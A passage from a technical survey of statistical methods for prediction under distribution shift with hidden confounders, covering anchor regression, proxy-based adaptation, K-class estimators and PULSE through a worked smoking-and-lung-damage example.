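| Anchor regression | 2.71 | 4.02 + 0.08s² | above 1.48 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 + 4s² | never |

The training regions now differ by 2 in smoking and by 6 in damage. As anchor regression gives more weight to the regional differences, its coefficient approaches 6/2 = 3. An analyst who treated the region as an instrument would wrongly report 3 as the causal effect of smoking. A coefficient of 3 would still predict damage well after further changes in dust.

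If the regions differ in cigarette prices, the same method gives a coefficient of 1.29. The resulting predictor's risk under a dust shift is 4.02 + 2.94s², which is higher than that of least squares at every s. Anchor regression protects against shifts in dust only if the anchor affected dust in the training data.

### Noisy measurements of the hidden cause

Often no observed anchor moves the hidden cause, but the training data contain a noisy proxy for it. Oberst and colleagues use such proxies to protect a linear predictor. They assume that no other variable in the system causes the shifting variable, but they allow for proxies that may be missing when the clinic makes its predictions.

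Suppose the clinic trains in a single region, where dust has variance 1 and least squares gives the coefficient 2. It wants protection in case the standard deviation of dust triples. The risk would then be the training risk plus 8(3 − b)², so the clinic needs to estimate (3 − b)², the part of the mean squared error that dust explains. If patients rate the dust at work as W = H + noise, and the noise has variance 1, regressing the prediction error R on W gives

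E[RW]² / E[W²] = (3 − b)²/2.

The noise doubles the variance of the rating and so halves the penalty. If the clinic ignores this, it protects itself against a variance of 5 instead of 9. It then chooses a coefficient of 2.67 instead of 2.8, which raises its risk at a variance of 9 from 4.6 to 4.78. Least squares would have a risk of 11 at that variance, so even this noisy rating gives most of the possible benefit.

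Oberst and colleagues prove that a noisy proxy always protects against a smaller set of shifts than the hidden variable would. If the clinic knew how much of the rating's variance was noise, it could increase the penalty to compensate. But it can't learn this from one proxy, even with unlimited data on smoking and damage. With several hidden variables, even knowing the noise level may not be enough, because the proxy may measure some of them better than others, and a larger penalty then overprotects against some shifts.

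A second rating Z with independent noise solves the problem. The clinic can replace the penalty with

E[RW]E[RZ] / E[WZ] = (3 − b)².

The noise in one rating is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it drops out of all three averages. Oberst and colleagues prove that two such proxies give the same guarantee as observing the hidden variable. This requires each proxy to respond to every direction in which the hidden variables can vary. If dust and heat are both confounders, a rating of dust and a rating of heat provide only one proxy for each.

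In their simulations, the two-proxy method matched anchor regression with the hidden variable observed, while the one-proxy method approached least squares as the proxy noise increased. In another simulation, one hidden variable shifted the causes of the outcome, and a second, which the proxies measured less well, shifted the outcome's effects. The one-proxy method gave more weight to the effects because the noise made the effects look less sensitive to shifts than they were.

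An analyst who knows the size of the coming shift can do better than prepare for the worst case. If average dust will rise by s while its variance stays the same, the clinic can predict 2X + s, which has a risk of 3 for every s. Oberst and colleagues call the general version *targeted anchor regression*. It uses the expected mean and covariance of the shifting variables to adjust both the coefficients and the intercept.

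They tested these methods on hourly air pollution data from five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth. Temperature served as the proxy and was unavailable to the main predictors at test time. In 11 of 20 cases, cross-validation chose no penalty, which gives ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the one-proxy method lowered the average mean squared error from 0.537 to 0.531. The targeted version, which used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season, lowered it to 0.525 and beat least squares in eight of the nine cases. These gains are small, but in the one case where the targeted version did worse, its error was only 0.001 higher.

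### Adapting to a new mix of subgroups

A clinic with unlabelled data from the new region can estimate how the hidden variable has shifted and change its predictions accordingly. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study a population made up of hidden subgroups U. They assume that only the sizes of the subgroups change, while the distribution of all other variables within each subgroup stays the same. If p refers to the training population and q to the new one, then

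q(Y | X) ∝ Σ_u p(Y | X, u) · p(u | X) · q(u)/p(u).

Suppose 20% of the training patients work in dusty trades. Of these patients, 80% smoke heavily, compared with 20% of the rest. Lung disease affects 90% of heavy smokers in dusty trades and 30% of other heavy smokers. Half of the heavy smokers in the training data work in dusty trades, so a heavy smoker has a 60% chance of having the disease. In a region where 80% of patients work in dusty trades, the formula gives a heavy smoker an 86% chance.

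The clinic can find the new subgroup sizes without observing outcomes. If 68% of patients in the new region smoke heavily, the share q in dusty trades must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.68, so q is 80%.

This calculation requires a record of each training patient's trade. Without one, the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needs two other variables in the training data: a proxy W, which depends only on the subgroup, and a *concept* C, which carries the whole effect of X on Y within each subgroup. In the clinic, C could be the amount of tar in the lungs, if smoking damages them only through tar.

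Smoking, the proxy and the disease are then independent among patients in the same subgroup with the same amount of tar. For a given amount of tar, the clinic makes a table of how often each combination of smoking and proxy occurs. This table is a sum with one term per subgroup. A second table, which counts only the patients with the disease, has the same terms, each multiplied by that subgroup's disease rate. Multiplying the inverse of the first table by the second gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the disease rates and whose eigenvectors determine how often each proxy value occurs in each subgroup. Linear equations then give the remaining quantities in the formula. The method doesn't identify which subgroup is which, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over all of them.

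For the argument to work, X and W must each have at least as many values as there are subgroups, and the subgroups must have different disease rates at the same level of the concept. Every subgroup in the new region must also occur in the training data. Some of these conditions cannot be tested because nobody observes the subgroups.

In a simulation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raised the share of one subgroup from 10% to 90% and measured how often a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. A model without adaptation scored 0.69. Reweighting the training data to match the new covariates, which assumes that the distribution of the outcome given the covariates hasn't changed, lowered the score to 0.33. A correction that assumes the distribution of the covariates given the outcome hasn't changed scored 0.68. A neural network built around the causal graph scored 0.81,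 compared with 0.92 for a method that knew the subgroups. A similar network without that structure did no better than the unadapted model.

*Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) also infers a discrete hidden confounder, using either a proxy or several training environments. It trains separate expert models and weights their predictions by the estimated probability of each subgroup.

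### Adapting without recovering the hidden variable

In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) avoid estimating the hidden variable. They look for a *bridge function* of the observed variables and the proxy that has the same average as the outcome for every value of the hidden variable. In the clinic, X + 2W is a bridge function because damage is X + 2H plus noise, and the noise in W averages to zero.

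The bridge function stays the same when dust shifts. In the new region, the clinic only has to learn the average rating at each level of smoking, which requires no data on lung damage. If dust has risen by s, that average is (X + s)/2, so the prediction becomes X + 2(X + s)/2 = 2X + s. This is the same as the targeted predictor, with a risk of 3, but the clinic doesn't need to know s in advance.

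Adding the rating to an ordinary regression gives the predictor 5X/3 + 2W/3. The rating's coefficient is too small because of the noise. This predictor's risk is 2.33 + 0.44s², which is lower than the bridge method's for shifts below 1.2 and higher for larger ones. It also needs a rating from every new patient.

The clinic can't learn the bridge function from one region. If average dust there is zero, the rating W averages X/2 and damage averages 2X, so both 2X and X + 2W fit the data. A second region with more dust rules out 2X. Tsai and colleagues therefore use several training environments, or a concept variable recorded in both the old and new settings. They estimate the function in two stages, first predicting the proxy from the other variables and then regressing the outcome on the predicted proxy.

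Their guarantee for several environments requires at least as many environments as the hidden variable has values. For a continuous hidden variable, no finite number is enough without further assumptions. They construct an example in which a wrong bridge function fits k environments perfectly and fails in the next one. The clinic doesn't have this problem because its bridge function is linear.

Adaptation had mixed results in a test on chest X-rays. The task was to predict whether a radiologist's report contained no findings, and Tsai and colleagues resampled the data to change how this outcome was related to the patient's sex. Age served as the proxy. With the report as the concept, adaptation recovered much of the accuracy lost in the shift, but this was a favourable case because the outcome labels came from the same reports. With two training environments and no concept, adaptation did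 no better than similar models without adaptation. They suggest that the environments may have been too few or too similar.

The proxy may also fail to distinguish some values of the hidden variable. For example, asking whether a job is dusty doesn't separate flour from asbestos. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) groups together the hidden values that the proxy doesn't distinguish. It proves that the best predictor for the new environment can still be found if the training environments mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. The proof also assumes that the proxy captures the hidden differences that matter for the outcome. This assumption fails if asbestos is more harmful than flour, because the answers won't show a rise in asbestos's share of dusty jobs.

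Their method chooses which cases to collect proxies for and uses a few outcomes from the new environment. In a simulation with a discrete proxy and the largest shift, it had a mean squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for the method of Tsai and colleagues and 0.47 for the mixture of experts. Fitting a model to the few new outcomes alone gave 0.28, and a benchmark with access to all the new data reached 0.11. The new outcomes may account for part of the advantage, so the comparison is a weak test of the theorem itself. All five data sets had simulated proxies and outcomes, so the method's performance with real proxies is unknown.

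### When the two kinds of shift call for opposite corrections

The best coefficient moves towards 1 to protect against shifts in smoking and towards 3 to protect against shifts in dust. If each can shift by up to k in either direction, the worst combination adds the same 4k² to the risk for every coefficient from 1 to 3. The best choice is then 2, because it has the lowest risk without a shift.

Training data can reveal this conflict if one anchor moves smoking and another moves dust, because no coefficient then makes the errors uncorrelated with both anchors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that in such a case, giving the anchors ever more weight leads to the coefficient with the smallest worst-case increase in risk, which is again 2 in the clinic. A single anchor that moves both smoking and dust can hide the conflict. For example, suppose dustier regions also have cheaper cigarettes,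 and each unit of direct change in smoking comes with two units of dust. The coefficient 7/3 then has a constant risk as long as that ratio holds.

Smoking records from the new region don't show which correction is right. If average smoking rises by 2, the records look the same whether the cause is cheaper cigarettes or dustier workplaces, but average damage rises by 2 with cheaper cigarettes and by 6 with dustier workplaces. Without a proxy, the modeller has to use outside knowledge to decide which shift to expect.

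A dust rating from the new region can settle the question, since its average rises only if dust has increased. In this linear example, the bridge method has a risk of 3 in both cases. But if a new rating form adds m points to every answer, the bridge method's risk rises to 3 + 4m². A shift of the same size in smoking or dust would raise the risk of using the coefficient 2 only to 3 + m².

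## How does anchor regression stay robust under hidden confounding?

Anchor regression needs an anchor variable, such as the region or hospital each training patient comes from, but unlike proxy methods, it doesn't need a measurement of the hidden cause. It uses the differences between these groups to make the predictor more robust to larger differences of the same kind. The clinic needs the anchor only for training, because the finished predictor doesn't use it.

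### The objective

Take a linear predictor with coefficients b, and measure all variables from their averages. A linear regression of the residual Y − b·X on the anchor splits it into two pieces: the *anchor part*, which the anchor predicts, and the remainder. Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose the coefficients that minimise

average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (anchor part)²,

where the analyst sets γ to zero or any positive number. If the anchor is a set of environments, the anchor part is simply the average error in each environment. A value of γ above 1 therefore penalises differences between the environments' average errors, as Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, point out.

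In the smoking example, the two regions differ in cigarette prices, and the equations are X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. The anchor part of the residual is (1 − b)A, and the objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

Its minimum is at b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2).

Three values of γ give familiar methods. With γ = 0, the anchor part doesn't count, and the result is the coefficient that smoking gets when the analyst adjusts for region, which is 2. With γ = 1, the objective is the ordinary squared error, so the result is the least-squares coefficient, 5/3. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches *two-stage least squares*, the standard method for instruments, which predicts the covariates from the anchor and then regresses the outcome on those predictions. Here that gives the causal coefficient, 1. (Economists have long used an algebraically equivalent family, the K-class estimators.)

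Anchor regression needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst multiplies the part of each variable that the anchor predicts by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs least squares on the transformed data. In the region with cheap cigarettes, average smoking and average damage are both 1. With γ = 5, the clinic raises both averages to 2.24 by adding 1.24 to every patient's values, and it subtracts 1.24 in the other region. Transformed smoking has variance 7 and covariance 9 with transformed damage, so the coefficient is 9/7, or about 1.29. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificially perturbed and warn that the regression's p-values and confidence intervals are not valid. If there are more covariates than observations, the analyst can add the usual lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero.

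### The guarantee and its proof

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that the objective equals a worst-case risk. Add the anchor to the linear model used for the growth law:

S = BS + e + KA,

where K contains the anchor's coefficients in each variable's equation, and the noise e is independent of A. In the test data, a shift v takes the place of KA. The theorem allows every shift whose size in any direction is at most √γ times the root-mean-square size of the training shifts in that direction. In symbols, (a·v)² ≤ γ × average of (a·KA)² for every vector a. Over this set, and for every b,

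worst-case risk of b = average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (anchor part)².

The proof takes three steps.

1. In the training data, the residual equals w(b)·e + w(b)·KA, where w(b) contains the weights from the growth law. Since e has mean zero and is independent of A, the anchor part is w(b)·KA and the remainder is w(b)·e.
2. By the growth law, the risk under a shift v is baseline(b) + (w(b)·v)². The baseline is the average of (w(b)·e)², which is the average squared remainder.
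3. By the definition of the set, the largest possible value of (w(b)·v)² is γ times the average of (w(b)·KA)², which is γ times the average squared anchor part.

The weights w(b) depend on coefficients and hidden variables that nobody observes. The analyst doesn't need them, because the anchor part of the residual shows how strongly the predictor responds to shifts in the anchor.

Londschien (2026) proves in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that the theorem still holds if the noise is only uncorrelated with the anchor, so some hospitals may have noisier data than others. The guarantee then refers to noise averaged over the training data, so the predictor's risk at a test hospital with unusually noisy records can exceed the bound even if the hospital's shift lies within the set.

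The table applies the theorem to the smoking example.

| γ | Coefficient | Risk without a shift | Largest shift covered | Worst-case risk up to that shift | Better than causal up to a shift of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 1 | 3.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 2.24 | 4.43 | 3.46 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 4.58 | 4 | 4.78 | 5.83 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 5 | any | 5 | – |

For shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24), the coefficient 1.29 has a worst-case risk of 4.43, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient and 5.44 for least squares. The last column equals √(2(γ + 1)), so in this system the clinic can underestimate the coming shift by a factor of 1.4 and still do better than with the causal coefficient.

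### When the anchor is not an instrument

Analysts often can't be sure that an anchor is an instrument. A region that has cheap cigarettes may also have worse hospitals, which affect lung damage directly. Suppose it does, and that this adds 0.5 to everyone's lung damage there and subtracts 0.5 in the other region:

Y = X + 2H + 0.5A + ε_Y.

The regions now differ by 2 in smoking and by 3 in damage, so the coefficient approaches 1.5 as γ grows. The clinic can no longer learn the causal effect of smoking from the regions, and it cannot detect the mistake with only these data.

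The theorem still applies, because K may contain coefficients for the outcome and the hidden variables as well as the covariates. The protected shifts are now those that raise smoking by t and add 0.5t directly to damage. Under these shifts, the coefficient 1.5 has a constant risk of 3.5, while the causal coefficient has a risk of 5 + t²/4. If only cigarette prices change, the coefficient 1.5 has a risk of 3.5 + t²/4 and the causal coefficient has a risk of 5, so the causal coefficient has the lower risk once t exceeds about 2.4.

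Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove that the limiting coefficients stay the same in a second study with different shifts in the same directions, provided that some predictor removes the anchor part completely and the noise covariance matrix changes only by a scale factor. Bühlmann calls this a "diluted form of causality" because the variables with large coefficients explain the outcome in a stable way over many perturbations, although they need not be its causes. In his simulation, the anchors affected the outcome directly. Anchor regression with γ = 7 predicted substantially better than least squares when the anchors moved about three times as far in the test data as in training. It had no advantage or was slightly worse when the test data had no extra movement.

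The proof also requires that nothing in the system affects the anchor, A. Suppose the anchor were the hospital and the sickest patients chose a particular one. Lung damage would then affect the anchor, so the noise would no longer be unrelated to A and the proof would fail.

### What happens when the set of parents is wrong

The theorem doesn't restrict which variables are covariates. Arrows between the covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables may point either way, and feedback loops are allowed if the equations have a unique solution. With one covariate, one hidden variable and one anchor, there are nine possible arrows and therefore 512 graphs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues cover them all, so the analyst doesn't have to say which graph is right.

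The clinic predicts lung damage from smoking and cough without knowing that cough is an effect. Suppose its training hospitals use two questionnaires, one that adds a point to every cough score and one that subtracts a point. Anchor regression then gives cough a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ). With γ = 16, this is 1/18, the same compromise that was minimax for questionnaire shifts of up to 4 points. The earlier calculation required the causal graph and a bound on the shift, whereas anchor regression gets the direction of the shift from the hospitals.

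An omitted cause becomes one of the hidden variables. In the air-pollution example, least squares in a single region gives the patients' rating a weight of 1/2. If pollution in the training regions varies by one unit above and below the average, anchor regression gives the rating a weight of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 0.86 for γ = 5. If the regions differ by the same amount in the rating form instead, the weight is 1/(2 + γ), or 0.14. Anchor regression therefore relies more on the proxy (the rating) when the anchor shifts the missing cause (pollution), and less when the anchor shifts the proxy directly.

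If the regions differ in pollution and the clinic has no rating, every predictor has the same anchor part, so no coefficient can reduce it, and the worst-case risk for γ = 5 is at least 7. The guarantee is still correct, but it shows only that the available covariates can't compensate for changes in pollution.

### Choosing γ

The simplest way to choose γ is to decide how much larger future shifts may be than those in the training data. Bühlmann and Ćevid stress that γ = 5 corresponds to shifts √5 times as large, not five times. A clinic that wants protection against shifts three times as large needs γ = 9.

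The analyst can also choose γ to minimise a percentile of the expected squared error across price levels. Suppose the regions have many different price levels A, with variance 1, and all the variables, including A, are normally distributed. The expected squared error at price level A is then baseline(b) + (1 − b)²A². Since A² is below 3.84 in 95% of cases, setting γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for any number of covariates, with γ equal to the chosen percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Their proof assumes normality but doesn't require a causal model.

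They advise against using this formula with real data, which are rarely normally distributed, and recommend cross-validation instead. The analyst leaves out whole environments, fits the model to the others for various values of γ, and keeps the value that minimizes a high percentile of the error in the environments left out. Bühlmann and Ćevid suggest minimizing the largest error instead. Either way, the analyst needs a fair number of environments, and future differences must resemble past ones. With only two regions, leaving one out would remove the differences the method learns from.

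Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the choice of γ on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington. They predicted the counts from the weather, with the day as the anchor. The 90th percentile of the daily error was lowest at γ ≈ 2, 10% below that of least squares. The formula would have given 2.7. For the 5th percentile, which describes unusually easy days, the best value was about 0.35. They chose these values on the same held-out days they used to measure the errors, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

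Raising γ has less effect when environments are small. Londschien shows that the square of the average error in a sample of n patients overstates the true value by the error variance divided by n, so a very large γ mostly penalises sampling noise. If all environments have n patients, the effective penalty can't exceed n, however large γ is. With 100 patients per environment, setting γ = 100 has about the same effect as γ = 50 would have with unlimited data.

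Environments of unequal size cause a different problem, because those with few patients have little influence on the penalty. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise giving every environment the same weight.

### When anchor regression and least squares agree

Sometimes the coefficients are the same for every γ, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call *anchor stability*. To check for this, the analyst only has to compare the coefficients at the two extremes of γ, because coefficients that minimise both the squared remainder and the squared anchor part also minimise every weighted sum of the two. Comparing least squares with anchor regression at any one other value of γ also works, because if the coefficients agree, both terms must be at their minimum.

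If some predictor can remove the anchor part completely, anchor stability means that the predictor's risk stays constant under shifts of any size in the anchor's directions. Refitting least squares to the shifted data would also give the same coefficients, so the clinic gives up no accuracy for this robustness.

If the graph also has no loops, some anchor directly affects each covariate, and no effects cancel by coincidence, then the coefficients are total causal effects and no hidden confounder links the covariates to the outcome. Total effects can differ from the causal coefficients. In the earlier example with unmeasured inflammation, if the regions differ only in smoking, every γ gives the total effect of 2 instead of the causal coefficient of 1.

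A variation on the clinic example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the clinic uses smoking and cough to predict lung damage, and the regions differ only in cigarette prices. Every γ then gives the same predictor, (X + Z)/2, even though cough doesn't cause lung damage. A new questionnaire that changed the cough scores would still make the predictions worse. No anchor shifted the cough score directly, so the data don't show how such a shift would affect the predictions.

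Now suppose the clinic uses smoking alone, dust is a hidden confounder, and the difference in hospital quality adds A to lung damage instead of 0.5A. Anchor regression then gives a coefficient of 2 for every γ, although the causal effect is 1. The region's direct effect happens to equal the bias from dust, and the theorem excludes such coincidences.

Anchor stability may be most useful for screening many possible associations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried this on the activity of 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues. They ranked the associations with a target gene by their smallest absolute coefficient for γ between 0 and 1, and checked how many of the top 20 also ranked highly in another tissue. More did than when they ranked by lasso regression. The task was hard because models fitted to one tissue predicted another slightly worse than a constant would. Some of the anchors were also computed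 partly from the gene data, so they didn't strictly meet the requirement that nothing in the system affects them.

### Where the protection stops

Anchor regression protects only against shifts in the directions the anchor moved the training data. For the earlier pair of hospitals, which differ by 2 units in smoking and 1 point in the questionnaire, the predictor approaches X/3 + 4Z/9 as γ grows. This limiting predictor has a risk of 0.56 for every shift that keeps the 2:1 ratio of smoking to questionnaire. At a third hospital that differs only in its questionnaire, by 4 points, its risk is 3.7, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

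A large γ can't fix this, because two hospitals provide only one equation for two coefficients. Berarducci and colleagues report a similar case, in which anchor regression with an environment indicator doesn't approach the causal coefficients however large γ becomes. More anchors add equations and cover more directions of shift, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that including anchors whose shifts won't occur again makes the predictor too conservative.

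The method also treats all observed directions alike. Londschien gives an example in which 90% of the training data have shifts of size 1 in one covariate and the other 10% have shifts of size 3 in a second covariate. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both covariates, so protecting against the rare shifts requires γ = 10. This value also protects against shifts of 3 in the first covariate, which never occurred, and reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien's variant instead penalises the average over the worst environments.

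The exact equality between the objective and the worst-case risk depends on linear equations and squared error. Predicting survival times, some of which are known only to exceed a limit, or ordered grades such as mild, moderate or severe requires a different measure of error. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood of a model for the whole distribution of the outcome. Its penalty uses *score residuals*, which measure how much an observation's log-likelihood changes when the model's intercept shifts slightly. With normal errors of constant variance, the method is the same as ordinary anchor regression.

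The guarantee is weaker, however. If the penalty is large enough to remove all correlation between the score residuals and the anchor, the average residual stays constant when the anchor changes, provided that this average depends linearly on the anchor. The rest of the residuals' distribution may change, and even a valid instrument doesn't identify the causal effect.

Kook and colleagues applied the method to house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with the town as the anchor, and predicted prices in each town from data on the others. A moderate penalty improved predictions for the hardest towns to predict, such as Beacon Hill, but worsened them for most other towns.

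## Are instrumental-variable and K-class estimators robust predictors?

Economists use instruments to estimate causal effects, usually with two-stage least squares. With enough data, the resulting predictor withstands large shifts but can predict poorly when shifts are small. K-class estimators, which economists have known since the 1950s, include weighted compromises between two-stage and ordinary least squares. These compromises predict better under bounded shifts, for the same reason that anchor regression does.

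### Two-stage least squares and weak instruments

In the first stage of two-stage least squares, the clinic in the smoking example predicts each patient's smoking from the region alone. The prediction is 1 where cigarettes are cheap and −1 where they are expensive. In the second stage, the clinic regresses lung damage on these predictions. Average damage in the two regions is also 1 and −1, so the regression gives the causal coefficient, 1. Dust, the hidden confounder, doesn't bias this estimate, because the predictions vary only with the region and average dust exposure is the same in both regions.

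Equivalently, two-stage least squares minimises the mean square of the residual's anchor part. If there are as many instruments as covariates, the minimum is zero, so the residuals are uncorrelated with the instruments in the training sample.

With one instrument and one covariate, the estimate is the regional difference in damage divided by the regional difference in smoking. Suppose prices barely affect smoking, so that X = 0.1A + H + ε_X. The true difference in smoking is then 0.2, but with 100 patients its standard error is about 0.28. If the sample differences are 0.02 in smoking and 0.5 in damage, the estimate is 25 instead of 1. Londschien (2025) explains in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* that with such weak instruments the estimate behaves like a ratio of two normal variables, which often takes extreme values.

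A common rule of thumb requires a first-stage F-statistic above 10. The F-statistic measures how much of the covariate's variation the instrument explains relative to noise. In this example, its expected value is 1.5 with 100 patients, and the clinic would need 1,800 patients to reach 10. With the original price difference, 18 patients would be enough.

### The K-class

Let X be the matrix of predictors and y the vector of outcomes. Let P be the matrix that replaces any variable with the part of it that the anchors predict. The K-class estimator with parameter κ is

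b(κ) = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy,  with W = (1 − κ)I + κP.

Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and κ = 1 gives two-stage least squares. In the smoking example the formula becomes (5 − 4κ)/(3 − 2κ), which falls from 5/3 to 1 as κ rises from 0 to 1.

Let L_OLS be the average squared residual and L_IV the average squared anchor part. For κ below 1, the K-class estimator minimises (1 − κ)L_OLS + κL_IV. Dividing by 1 − κ doesn't change the minimum, so it also minimises

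L_OLS + κ/(1 − κ) · L_IV.

Anchor regression minimises the squared remainder plus γ times the squared anchor part, which equals L_OLS + (γ − 1)L_IV. It therefore matches the K-class estimator when κ = 1 − 1/γ. For example, γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8, and the coefficient on smoking is 9/7 in both.

Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, use this connection to prove a robustness theorem. Fix κ at any value from 0 up to but not including 1. In the test data, let a new variable v, uncorrelated with the noise, take the place of the anchors A. Allow every v that satisfies

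E[vvᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ]/(1 − κ),

where the inequality holds in every direction. Among all linear predictors that use the chosen variables, the K-class predictor, fitted to unlimited data, then has the smallest worst-case risk. With κ = 0.75, the theorem covers shifts up to twice as large as those in training. The proof follows that of the anchor theorem.

The K-class theorem also lets the analyst use some of the anchors as predictors. Suppose the clinic can look up the cigarette price level in every new region. For every κ below 1, the K-class predictor is 2X − A, the same as least squares on smoking and region. Its error is H − ε_X + ε_Y, so its risk is 3 however far prices move, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. Other changes in smoking, such as those from an advertising campaign, still increase the risk.

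The theorem assumes unlimited data, so Jakobsen and Peters also simulated samples of 2,000 observations from a confounded system with one covariate. In theory, the K-class estimator with κ = 0.75 has a smaller worst-case risk than both ordinary and two-stage least squares when the largest possible shift is between 1.37 and 3. At a largest shift of 2, its worst-case risk was smaller than theirs in all 50 repetitions. But the range of largest shifts for which it was best varied widely, from 1.27–2.15 in one sample to 1.46–5.54 in another.

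### Why wrong assumptions don't break the guarantee

Jakobsen and Peters list three mistakes that usually prevent two-stage least squares from finding the causal coefficients:

- The analyst leaves out a covariate that affects the outcome and that the instruments move.
- An instrument affects the outcome directly.
- An instrument affects a hidden cause of the outcome.

In each case the instrument is related to the error term in the equation the analyst fits. The robustness theorem still holds. Like the anchor theorem, it doesn't need valid instruments, because the anchors may affect any variable in the system as long as the noise is unrelated to them.

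Suppose the region with cheap cigarettes also has dirtier air. Pollution is 0.5A plus noise of variance 1, and each unit of pollution adds one unit of damage. The clinic leaves pollution out, so two-stage least squares now gives smoking a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1. The table shows the worst-case risk when the regional variable moves by up to √5, the bound for κ = 0.8.

| Method | Coefficient of smoking | Worst-case risk |
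|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 7.25 |
| Ordinary least squares | 1.83 | 4.61 |
| Two-stage least squares | 1.5 | 4.50 |
| K-class, κ = 0.8 | 1.64 | 4.36 |

The causal coefficient does worst because pollution rises along with smoking, and the coefficient does not account for that. The comparison holds only while prices and pollution keep moving together as they did in training.

*Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) addresses the same problem by adding a different penalty, on the size of the coefficients, to two-stage least squares. This protects against all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The paper notes that doubts about an instrument's validity can persist however large the sample is. The estimates can reach the causal coefficients as the sample grows even if this penalty doesn't shrink to zero, whereas an ordinary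 ridge penalty normally has to.

### When the data choose κ

The theorem requires a κ fixed in advance, but some well-known K-class estimators calculate it from the data. Limited information maximum likelihood (LIML) picks the coefficients whose residuals have the smallest anchor part relative to the remainder. Its κ is at least 1, which moves the estimate away from ordinary least squares. This helps when estimating causal effects with many weak instruments, because the first stage then overfits and pulls two-stage least squares towards the ordinary least squares estimate. In data on 3,010 American men, Londschien estimates the effect of a year of education on log wages as 0.073 with ordinary least squares, 0.145 with two-stage least squares and 0.172 with LIML.

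Fuller estimators subtract a small amount from LIML's κ, which makes extreme estimates less likely. Their κ can be below 1, but it still varies from sample to sample, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Jakobsen and Peters propose another data-driven choice, the *p-uncorrelated least squares estimator* (PULSE). It works in three steps.

1. For candidate coefficients b, calculate T(b) = n · L_IV(b)/L_OLS(b), where n is the number of observations. The ratio is the share of the squared residuals that the instruments predict.
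2. Accept b if T(b) is no larger than the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per anchor. With one anchor, this limit is 3.84.
3. Among the accepted coefficients, choose those with the smallest L_OLS.

The accepted set can have an awkward shape, which makes it hard to search directly. But Jakobsen and Peters prove that, whenever the two-stage estimate passes the test comfortably, the solution is the K-class estimate with the smallest non-negative κ that passes. Since T falls steadily as λ = κ/(1 − κ) rises, bisection can find this value. The search starts with λ between 0 and 2, squares the upper limit until the estimate there passes the test, then keeps halving the interval.

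In the smoking example, if the sample averages match the true ones, PULSE gives the following results.

| Patients | κ | Coefficient | Largest shift covered by a fixed κ of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 3.6 |

With 30 patients, the test can't reject ordinary least squares, so PULSE returns it. As the sample grows, the test becomes stricter and the coefficient approaches the causal one. Jakobsen and Peters prove this convergence when the instruments are valid and numerous enough to identify the causal coefficients. The amount of protection therefore depends on the clinic's sample size, not on how far prices may move. A clinic that can bound future shifts would do better to set κ itself.

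### What a failed test signals

If there are more instruments than coefficients to estimate, there may be no coefficients that pass the test. In the earlier example, an anchor that moves smoking requires a coefficient of 1, while one that moves dust requires a coefficient of 3. PULSE gives a warning when the two-stage estimate fails the test, and the analyst can then use another estimator. The failure suggests that an instrument is invalid or that the true relation is not linear.

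Milder violations can make a wrong model look unusually precise. Londschien points out that for the closely related Anderson–Rubin test, slight misspecification shrinks the set of accepted coefficients, and greater misspecification empties it. With one instrument and one covariate, some coefficient always passes, so the test can't detect that a region also has worse hospitals.

With fewer instruments than covariates, many combinations of coefficients leave the residuals uncorrelated with the instruments, and PULSE looks for the most accurate one. Suppose the clinic also records the cough score, Z = Y + V. No regression on smoking, cough or both leaves residuals uncorrelated with the region, so a method that searches only for invariant subsets finds none. With enough data, PULSE approaches X/6 + 5Z/6, whose risk is 0.83 for any change in cigarette prices. This predictor relies heavily on the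 cough score, so a questionnaire that shifts the scores by more than about 2.4 points makes its risk higher than that of the causal coefficient.

### How PULSE performs

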